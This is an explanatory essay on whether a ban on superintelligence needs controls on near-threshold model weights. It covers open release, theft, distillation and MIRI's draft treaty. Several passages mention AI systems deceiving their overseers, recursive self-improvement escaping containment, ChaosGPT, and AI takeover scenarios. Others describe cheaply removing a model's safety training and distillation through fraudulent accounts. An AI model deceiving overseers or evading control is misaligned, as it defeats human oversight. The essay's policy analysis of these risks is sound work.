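# Spread of near-threshold AI model weights and the enforceability of a later ban on superintelligence

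## What a ban on superintelligence would cover and how model weights spread

Superintelligence usually means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Since October 2025, a growing number of scientists, public figures and legislators have asked governments to ban its development, and by September 2026 there were bills to do so in the United States and the United Kingdom (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

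A ban on superintelligence would forbid models above some threshold and leave those just below it legal. Developers could still train the legal models, sell access to them and publish them for anyone to download. Some of these will be near-threshold models, which modest further work might push over the threshold. If thousands of people already hold copies when the ban takes effect, that work may be all it takes to produce a forbidden system, on computers that no regulator knows about. One response is precursor controls, which are rules on training, releasing or securing near-threshold models. Whether a ban needs them depends first on what a model physically is and how it gets from one holder to another.

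### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. During training, a program feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The weights store everything the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run, copy and change the model.

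Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge and varied body of text, images or other data through the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, the developer refines the model and may fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training takes a lot of labour but much less computing power than pre-training. Inference is the running of the finished model to get an answer.

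Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying its weights costs almost nothing by comparison. Much of the later argument depends on this difference. Whoever receives the copy doesn't have to repeat pre-training. The same experts found that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can do both.

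Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations they use. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or four trillion trillion operations, to train its R1 model, according to an estimate in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. R1 was below that threshold but still matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Training FLOP are only a loose guide to a model's ability, because better methods get more out of each operation every year.

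### Hosting a model and handing it over

A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own servers and let people send requests to the model (a closed model), or put the weights online for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a closed model through a programming interface, and some publishers release their training code and data along with the weights. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most releases leave out the data and code that the term normally implies. The distinction that matters for a ban is whether the weights have left the developer's control.

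Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do and a publisher of weights cannot. Their list comes down to four powers:

- A host can monitor use. It sees the requests that come in, can look for suspicious patterns and can investigate abuse. A publisher learns nothing about what happens on other people's machines.
- A host can revoke access, or slow it down, for one customer or for a whole country. A publisher has no account to close.
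- A host can update the model or its filters for every user at once. A publisher can issue a safer version, but users of the old one need not switch.
- A host can withdraw the model altogether. A publisher can take down its own download page, and the copies that people have already made keep working.

A host can see a lot about how its models are used, but none of its powers is fully reliable. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company traced some of the traffic misusing its Claude models to specific researchers at a rival laboratory. It also reports that a single reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, with new accounts replacing the banned ones.

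Publishers keep a little influence over released weights. They can attach licence terms, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) considers these hard to enforce and cites reports of Chinese military use of Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition. Download sites such as Hugging Face can also delist a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, delisting is a real barrier for casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else saved or rehosted.

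A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, co-wrote the framework, so it is not a hostile account of openness. The framework recommends using the time before release. For its GLM-5.3 model, Z.AI first gave access to vetted security partners, then opened the model more widely through a hosted service, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Releasing a model in these stages delays the irreversible step and gives the developer a chance to cancel it.

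### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a ban is one sentence long. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, launched it on 22 October 2025 with backers as far apart as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments would not lift before two conditions hold:

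1. there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
2. there is "strong public buy-in".

The institute's page for the Statement counts 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

This is a conditional ban, which ends when its conditions are met. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would instead make the prohibition permanent (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, has denied that it amounts to a ban "in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The conditions are meant to make everyone wait until the science is ready and the public agrees. A group that secretly used a downloaded model to build superintelligence would bypass both conditions. Nobody knows how long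 the wait would be, so stocks of near-threshold models could keep growing for years in the meantime.

The ban's threshold depends on which definition of superintelligence is used. The text that introduces the Statement describes systems that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" of them. Current models do very well on some hard problems and poorly on some easy ones, so the gap between "most" and "essentially all" could be wide. A model in that gap would be illegal under the press release's definition but a legal near-threshold model under the introductory text's.

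The Statement has no provisions on models below the line, wherever it falls, including who may train them, whether developers may publish their weights, or how well companies must guard them. These omissions are weak evidence of the institute's views, because it wanted a short text that would show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. The press release includes praise for "controllable AI tools" for health, energy and education, which suggests that the organisers did not want to ban everything below the line. But a government turning the Statement into law would have to decide how to treat those models. Scher and colleagues, who wrote their draft treaty as one way to put the Statement into practice, chose to restrict training and research well below the line.

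### Three routes by which a capability spreads

Open release is the most visible way that model weights spread. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI followed that August with its first open-weight models since 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. A newer analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If the lag stays about that short, anyone will be able to download a model comparable to today's best closed ones within a year.

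Weights that a developer meant to keep private can still spread through theft or leaks. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of anyone stealing a model's weights, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, including Microsoft's email systems. Security varies widely between companies, and researchers doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable state attackers. Thefts would matter even if they were rare, because closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and a thief faces none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a company with a reputation to protect.

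Distillation can spread a model's capabilities without its weights changing hands. Someone collects many answers from a strong model and trains another model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own systems. DeepSeek reportedly spent $10,000, excluding pre-training, to fine-tune its V3 model on reasoning produced by R1. Rivals can do the same through ordinary customer accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The largest of the three campaigns, by MiniMax, was still running when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

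That September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and alleged, among other things, that Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

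For a ban, how distillation works matters more than whether it is legitimate. Distillation lets others copy a model's capabilities even if its developer keeps the weights closed. The copyist needs a capable model of its own to start from and gets only an imitation, whereas downloading or stealing the weights gives the original. If a company distils a closed model and then publishes the imitation's weights, anyone can keep a copy of the imitation, while the closed model was available only as a hosted service.

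### The argument for precursor controls, in steps

Put in order, the case that a ban must reach further down runs like this:

1. The ban applies only at the threshold of superintelligence.
2. Near-threshold models are therefore legal until someone pushes one across.
3. Developers will release some of these models openly, and thieves or insiders will take others.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
5. Some of the people who hold a copy will be able to carry it over the threshold.
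6. Regulators will not be able to find or stop all of them.
7. So a ban that is to be effective needs precursor controls.

Distillation adds more near-threshold models at step 3, including some built by companies that never had a leading model of their own.

The first two steps only describe a ban like the Statement's, and a legislator who dislikes them can write a different ban. Step 4 has wide support. Tse and colleagues, who favour open release in many cases, accept it as readily as critics of open release do. The disagreements are about steps 3, 5, 6 and 7.

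On step 3, nobody doubts that companies publish strong models today, but it is open to dispute whether they will keep doing so as the models approach the threshold, how far behind the closed frontier those models will be, and whether closed developers can protect their weights from a determined state.

The technical argument is sharpest at step 5. Crossing the threshold means making a model able to do much more than it already can. Removing its safeguards is a different task, and a cheap one. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, which made the model willing to do what it could already do. Tse and colleagues note that even running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which would leave the job to well-resourced groups. However, recent gains have increasingly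 come from post-training and inference, which a holder of weights can carry out without repeating the original training run.

The difficulty of step 6 also depends on the answer to step 5. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing the line undetected, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of *n* holders succeeds is then 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 1 percent for ten holders and about 63 percent for a thousand. People who think only a handful of organisations could ever do it consider the policing problem manageable, particularly if the work needs large clusters of chips that inspectors can locate, while those who expect thousands of capable holders think no inspectorate could solve it. The independence assumption is doubtful, since a single published technique could raise everyone's chances at once.

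Step 7 divides even people who agree on the facts. Some accept it and want rules on release and security well before the line. Others think it is enough for a government to control large training runs and the chips they need. A third group would leave weights open until there is evidence that releasing them causes harm. This group can cite Tse and colleagues, who left loss of control off their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, though they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Step 7 also depends on an unstated premise, that precursor controls would work. If developers in one large country kept publishing near-threshold models, controls everywhere else would slow the spread of copies but not prevent it.

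## The view that a ban must reach models below the threshold

People who accept the last step of that argument want the law to apply well before anyone is close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues made the most detailed version of this case in a draft treaty published in November 2025. They think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably escape human control and could kill everyone. But their reasons for stopping early don't depend on how likely that is, because anyone who wants a ban, for whatever reason, has to decide how far short of superintelligence it should start.

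### Why stop before the dangerous model exists

Scher and colleagues argue against letting AI advance and pausing only when it becomes dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, they say, so a limit that governments set just below the danger point may turn out to be above it. They add that computing hardware keeps spreading, and that governments may begin to build secret facilities once they see what is at stake.

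More importantly, they reply that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained," because regulators would have more to police afterwards. As long as no dangerous model exists, it is enough to prevent large training runs, which require thousands of expensive chips. Once a dangerous model exists, anyone who runs it can do harm, so governments must control inference as well as training. The draft treaty concentrates on training, and its drafters warn that controls on inference would be more invasive.

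Inspectors could restrict training physically because, with the methods of 2025, it needs far more data traffic between chips than inference does. They could connect the chips in a data centre with slow cables, which would leave the owner able to run models but not to train large ones. But cable speed cannot separate harmless from dangerous uses of a model that is already running. To do that, inspectors would need to know what the model is being used for, and when someone runs a downloaded copy, there is no host to observe its use.

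The hardest case is a model that can do AI research. Scher and colleagues worry that such a model could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on hardware. A holder might then use the model to work out how to cross the threshold without a large training run. Unlike most dangerous precursors, such as the ingredients of a chemical weapon, a near-threshold model might do much of the remaining work itself.

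In August 2025 the same authors judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. Their plan relies on that judgement to justify concentrating on training. The judgement is now more than a year old and models have improved a great deal since, so it is the part of their case that most needs reassessing.

### What the draft treaty would prohibit

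The treaty would begin with the United States and China and take in other countries later. Its Article II defines superintelligence more narrowly than usual, as an AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the working rules count computation instead:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
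| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, including further training of any model older than the treaty | Prohibited |
| Group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

An international technical body could change these limits, but either founding country could veto a change. The body could also grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Anyone who trained a model over the limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

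The thresholds are cautious guesses. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* attributes them to fundamental uncertainty about how much computation a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training.

The chip limit exists to make the training limit enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which MIRI's *Summary* compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours. So the treaty would leave small clusters alone and send inspectors to the large ones. Countries would have 120 days to find and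 declare every covered cluster, though MIRI's timetable allows two years to locate the smallest.

Limits on computation become less effective if researchers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities with less of it, and Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here as the only way to stop capabilities from advancing under a fixed computing limit.

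The treaty has no end date. Its authors suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once several things are in place:

- a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of solving such problems over years;
- a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring.

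They think this could take decades. These conditions are technically stricter than those in the Statement on Superintelligence, but they don't include a separate test of public consent.

### Models that people already hold

Anyone can download models that exceed the training limit. By the draft's estimates, DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the computation the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, took five times as much. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have often set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. But inspectors can't watch every copy of R1 being deleted the way they can watch a ship being scrapped.

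The draft treaty's notes on Article IV say it is "not feasible to prevent people from using" openly released models, but feasible to prevent large modifications to them. The draft therefore defines post-training to include any training of a model that is older than the treaty. Without this clause, someone could take a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and legally add almost another 10^24. The clause limits the addition to 10^23 FLOP, or 2.5 percent of the compute DeepSeek used for R1.

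How much protection this gives depends on what a holder can do with 10^23 FLOP or less. It also depends on detection, where the draft's numbers are less consistent. If 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, they reach 10^23 in 73 days. A holder who ran them for that long without approval would break the treaty, which requires permission for anything above 10^22, but would be using hardware that the treaty leaves unmonitored. By comparison, the same hardware would need about two years to reach the limit on new training.

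A larger gap is that none of the treaty's fifteen articles stops a developer from publishing the weights of a legal model or sets a standard for guarding weights against theft. The research rules do cover publication, because countries may not share banned research or let others conduct it. So a scientist could break the treaty by publishing a new method for improving R1, while a company could lawfully publish the weights of an approved new model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

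The authors know about the problem, since they list proliferation controls among the conditions for lifting the ban. In an appendix on early steps, they also recommend better security for AI projects and talks with China on standards for open weights, in connection with biological and similar weapons. The omission may be deliberate, since a low limit on training leaves fewer dangerous weights to publish or steal, or it may be an oversight. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the team's treaty text as a starting point that possibly contains "foolish mistakes". The technical body might be able to fill the gap later, because the draft lets it elaborate the list of dangerous activities, but models published before the treaty took effect would already be out of reach.

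### Rules on release and security

Three of the treaty's four authors had been more explicit four months earlier. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the tools governments would need for a halt and compares five plans that might use them. It concludes that security measures and limits on open release are essential for most of the plans, "as proliferation could make control of models impossible."

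Their list has six tools against proliferation, and they graded how ready each was:

- Governments could limit the open release of high-risk models, or require structured access, which means that a developer keeps the weights and serves a restricted set of users. Neither needs any new technology.
- Developers could secure their weights, and also their unpublished methods, against theft. Both would take significant effort.
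- Developers could build models that run only on particular hardware, or that resist fine-tuning. Both lacked even functional prototypes in July 2025.

The last two tools would make an escaped copy less useful. The others work only while the developer still has sole control of the weights, which is a strong practical reason to act before release.

Acting late would also put more people under surveillance. One of the five plans, which Barnett and colleagues call "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that governments do little until AI has caused substantial harm. They hope that a halt under this plan could leave personal computers alone, but not if sufficiently advanced models have proliferated. In an appendix on emergencies, they consider how to shut down an AI system that had spread across ordinary computers. Their ideas for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and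 disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses. They don't know whether any of these would work. Supporters of precursor controls can fairly argue that a rule on publication would be less intrusive.

A limit on open release also appeals to people who don't support a ban. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project aimed at dominance. They worry about open weights because of terrorism. They argue that a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction has "irreversibly proliferated" once its developer publishes it, and that terrorists are far more likely than states to use it for a biological attack. They propose an international red line against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

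The proposed red line addresses biological danger, so it would help a ban on superintelligence only incidentally. A model could be expert in virology but far from superintelligence, and a developer might remove the biological knowledge from a near-threshold model and then publish it. The two rules would still overlap a good deal in practice, because very capable general models tend to be good at biology too.

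Hendrycks and colleagues ask for less protection against theft than a ban would need. They want companies to protect weights from well-resourced terrorists and from insiders with ideological motives, but they consider security against the most capable states implausible. They say it could take years and would drive away foreign staff, and that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. They accept that a rival power may hold a stolen copy because they rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain it. For a ban, this is a problem because that rival is one of the holders best able to develop the copy past the ban's threshold. Article XII of the draft treaty makes a comparable threat by authorising cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone building superintelligence, but such a threat works only if somebody finds the project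 in time.

### Holders who take no precautions

The dangerous holders discussed so far intend to build a forbidden system, but a careless holder may also be dangerous. Most research on keeping powerful AI under control assumes that whoever runs the system wants to control it and will make some sacrifices to do so. Someone with downloaded weights doesn't have to make any, and can give the model any goal. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up a program called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but the same experiment with a much more capable model would be far more serious.

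A common reply is that closed models will stay ahead, so the leading companies will see any dangerous behaviour first and can warn everyone else. For this to work, a company must recognise the danger and disclose it, possibly at great commercial cost. Experts must agree that it is serious, although they have disagreed about what experiments in which models deceived their overseers mean. Every other capable developer must then stop publishing model weights, and governments must be ready to compel those that refuse. All of this must happen before an open model catches up, which may take only a few months.

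Governments have done little to prepare for such a moment. The US government has a voluntary programme for reviewing models before release, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Those are the models that nobody can withdraw after a bad result.

Another reply is that governments with stronger closed models could neutralise whatever careless people do with weaker open ones. This might work, but they would have to monitor private computers worldwide, including in countries that had not agreed to it. That is close to the universal surveillance that many people hope to avoid by leaving open models alone.

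These arguments show that nobody has a good plan for loss of control in open models, but not that precursor controls would be a good plan. A rule against publishing weights would need to hold almost everywhere, because one capable developer outside it could supply the whole world. To deal with copies already in circulation, a government would also have to punish possession, and decades of laws against piracy have not kept people from copying films and software. Someone can also accept the danger and still value open models as a check on the few companies that would otherwise control the technology.

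Another reason to act before release applies even if today's open models are harmless. A model will become capable of more than testers find at publication, because people discover better ways to train and use old weights, and someone may later apply a newer model's method to an older one. A government that approves a release therefore also approves whatever others can make of the model for as long as the ban lasts. A conditional ban might last decades, so a safety margin that looks generous at release may later prove too small.

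### Whether the controls are necessary, and whether they would be enough

The case for precursor controls includes the claims that a ban would fail without them and that it would succeed with them. These claims need different evidence.

MIRI's writings appear to conflict on the first claim. Barnett and colleagues call limits on release essential to most plans for a halt. But Scher and colleagues propose a treaty without such limits and say they believe it would be "technically sufficient" if governments implemented it today. If they are right, limits on release were not strictly necessary in November 2025.

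The two positions are compatible once timing is considered. If a treaty stops training early, while open models are still weak, there is little to contain. If governments wait until near-threshold models exist, they need to have kept those models from spreading before the ban. A low limit on training and a limit on release can partly replace each other, and the longer governments go without the training limit, the more they need the release limit. A ban that applies only at superintelligence, like the one in the Statement, has no early limit on training, so it needs rules on release and security more than other designs do, if any design does.

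The evidence for the second claim is thinner. Scher and colleagues tie their confidence to a package that includes chip monitoring, research limits and the threat of force, so it is little evidence of what precursor controls could do alone. They also caution that new methods might need much less computation, or get more out of running a model than out of training it, and they already saw early signs of the latter. They add that countries outside the treaty might go ahead and that members might cheat. Since then, MIRI has published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match an existing capability may fall by a factor of as much as 60 a year, far faster than the threefold rate in the draft. If that is right, the treaty's fixed thresholds would go out of date much sooner than planned.

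Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution. They want it to give governments time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. This approach suits a threat like bioterrorism, where better defences reduce the harm. Scher and colleagues doubt that any defence would work against superintelligence, so for them the extra time is useful only if researchers solve the safety problem or governments build a lasting system of control.

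Imperfect controls can still be worth having. Suppose again, for illustration, that each capable holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing the threshold undetected. Cutting the number of holders from a thousand to a hundred would lower the chance that at least one succeeds from about 63 percent to about 10 percent. That is a large gain, but 10 percent is still high for a ban that a single success would defeat. The number of holders matters much less if crossing the threshold always takes a training run so large that inspectors would find it. Governments could then concentrate on the chips.

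## The view that stopping large training runs is enough

Some people who want a halt would control training but not open weights. danielms (2026) states this position most clearly in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, and so has a commercial interest in keeping them legal. But the post also says that AI companies will not regulate themselves and that somebody "with a big stick" has to make them stop.

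The danger that most worries danielms is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. If that continues for long enough, it could end in an AI that nobody can contain. The post makes three claims about where open weights fit in:

- Current open-weight models are not about to start this process, because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work for long enough on their own.
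- Organisations outside the leading labs could not use them for it either, because training and AI research take enormous amounts of computing power.
- The leading labs' internal models are far ahead of open ones, and the gap is probably widening.

On this view, the immediate remedy is to stop frontier AI development. In the post, danielms calls this "a very specific ask" that requires no ban on open weights, data centres or AI in general. Such measures may sometimes be useful, according to danielms, but they aren't necessary and could be counterproductive.

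### How well the claims hold today

The claim about computing power has some independent support. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, observes that only the few frontier labs, particularly OpenAI and Anthropic, use thousands of AI agents at once to improve their own work. Lambert does not support the halt movement and finds the step from current incidents to human extinction "very religious".

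A result from the startup Intology is mixed evidence for this view. Its Locus software uses language models to do research, and the company tested it on PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model. Locus scored 44.7 percent, a record, and beat the human baseline when Intology gave it far more computing power, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). So a company outside the leading labs can already automate part of improving an open-weight model. Locus needed a lot of computing power, as danielms would predict, but a startup could supply it. Still, raising benchmark scores is a much smaller task than building superintelligence.

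As evidence that the gap is widening, danielms cites *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. According to AP's summary (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is indirect evidence, since a faster Anthropic widens the gap only if open developers have not sped up as much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, says the gap is narrowing. Both could be right, because danielms is comparing open models with systems that the labs keep for internal use.

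These claims are all about the present, which is reasonable for a post about the "immediate" problem. A ban also has to deal with the models that exist when it starts and what people do to them afterwards.

### Controlling training and controlling publication

Controls on publication limit who can hold a model once it exists. If governments stop training early enough, nobody builds a near-threshold model, so there is none to publish or steal. The argument for precursor controls then fails at its third step, which assumes that such models will spread. The MIRI treaty's low limit on training would work in much the same way.

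Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, separates the two controls in a thought experiment. Frontier training has stopped, but the weights of Claude Fable and GPT Astra, or of equally good open models, are public. Each year, each team may fine-tune them with perhaps a hundredth of the computing power used for the original training. Guthmann asks how much of AI's benefit the world would then lose. This arrangement would appeal to someone who agrees with danielms because people could keep and adapt the tools they have while the frontier did not advance.

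Some in the halt movement would regulate the release of models as well as their training. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants controls on training and would also allow a model to be deployed only if it has no dangerous capabilities. It warns against relying entirely on tests to establish that. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, would instead require companies to release the weights of any model on the day they offer it to the public. Gold expects this to slow the frontier, presumably because companies would struggle to earn back the cost of training. If Gold is wrong, the weights of every near-threshold product would become public. The rule would also exempt internal models, which are the ones danielms fears most.

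There is also a political argument for the narrower demand, because rules on open weights have organised opponents. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records that 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter defending open weights in July 2026, and that OpenAI added its name later. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that banning them now isn't worth the political capital. Still, leaving weights alone would be unlikely to win over Nvidia or OpenAI, which would lose far more from a halt to frontier training than from a rule on publication. It might win over independent researchers, hobbyists and small companies that build on open models.

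### How early the stop has to come

If governments forbid anyone to train a model better than the best one that exists when the halt begins, open developers, who are behind, may lawfully catch up unless a lower limit applies to them. Before long, anyone could download a model as capable as the best closed one was at the halt. For the halt to be enough, both today's open models and the best closed model, even if unreleased, would therefore have to be harmless in anyone's hands.

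This is awkward for danielms, who wants to halt now because the labs' internal models may soon be able to improve themselves. A model on the verge of doing that is a near-threshold model, and its weights would still be on a company's servers after the halt. The more urgent the reason for halting, the less safe it is to leave those weights unregulated. Supporters of the view could put the limit well below the current frontier, as the MIRI treaty does, so that open developers may not catch up, but that wouldn't deal with the models that already exist. They could also require the labs to guard or destroy the models they have. This rule would apply to a handful of companies and not affect ordinary users of open models, but it would still be a precursor control.

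There may be little time left for an early stop. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 at not far under 50 percent. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Some internal models may already be near-threshold if such forecasts are roughly right, but if the forecasts are much too early, a halt in the next year or two could still come in time to make rules on publication unnecessary.

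The bill that danielms points to differs from the narrow demand. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. Developing many near-threshold models would therefore be illegal, so the bill needs no separate rule on publishing their weights, and the summary lists none. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues against the bill on the grounds that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits it would ban. If that is right, it is also too late to stop short of the bill's own line.

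The bill's timetable is a bigger problem for danielms's view. The pause on advanced development lasts only until a new federal agency has set up rules and a review process, whereas the ban on superintelligence is permanent. Once the pause ended, companies could again train models up to the ban's threshold. The agency would then have to decide whether approval to build a model includes permission to publish it, a question that an early stop was supposed to avoid.

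### If near-threshold weights are already public

A halt to large training runs could come after thousands of people have downloaded a near-threshold model. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, warns that later progress in safety does not make older models safer. Their safeguards get easier to break as attackers improve, while some of their capabilities, particularly in biology, stay just as dangerous.

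The best reply is that once the weights have spread, a rule against publishing them would be useless too. Computing power would then be the main thing left to control, as the training-first camp proposes. This seems right as advice for after a late halt, but it doesn't show that governments were wise to allow publication beforehand.

Much then depends on how the limit treats further training of old models. Guthmann's yearly allowance, a hundredth of a model's original training compute, grows with the model. For DeepSeek's R1, it comes to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half of what the MIRI treaty would permit in a single post-training run. For a hypothetical near-threshold model that took 10^27 FLOP to train, it is 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the treaty's limit for an entirely new model and a hundred times its limit for post-training. A supporter of this view should therefore prefer a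 fixed limit, since a fractional one would permit the most additional training on the models closest to the threshold.

A cap on large runs might also hold back people with small computers. Many improvements in training methods are scale-dependent, helping little in small runs and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a design saves about 10 percent in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Someone limited to small runs would gain little from such a method and might never notice that it works. This is only modestly reassuring, because Davidson was asking about AI companies, for which he thinks the effect is small, and because a downloaded model already benefits from whatever large-scale methods its developer used.

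A limit on training also has to be enforceable, and some supporters of a halt think it isn't. In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Knaan Harpaz (2026) argues that governments should stop the production and sale of new AI chips for training clusters, because data centres are easy to hide and chip factories are not. He concedes that chips already installed would keep working, but considers small-scale cheating irrelevant because frontier training takes more than 50,000 chips. That figure is for training a frontier model from scratch. If someone can push a downloaded model past the threshold with a few hundred chips, small-scale cheating is the main problem, and a halt to production would take years to reduce it much.

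### If only one country halts

If the United States stopped frontier training and China did not, near-threshold models would still appear. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Chinese developers would catch up with American models and then pass them, and anyone in the United States could download the results.

PauseAI accepts the point and wants the pause to be global. In a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the group says it does not expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage with a long pause unless others do the same. A unilateral halt also loses the support of people who might otherwise be sympathetic. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, thinks a temporary pause of some years may be necessary but opposes the bill, partly because its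 ban would be permanent and unilateral. The sponsors want international agreements and export controls, but the American ban would take effect whether or not these were in place.

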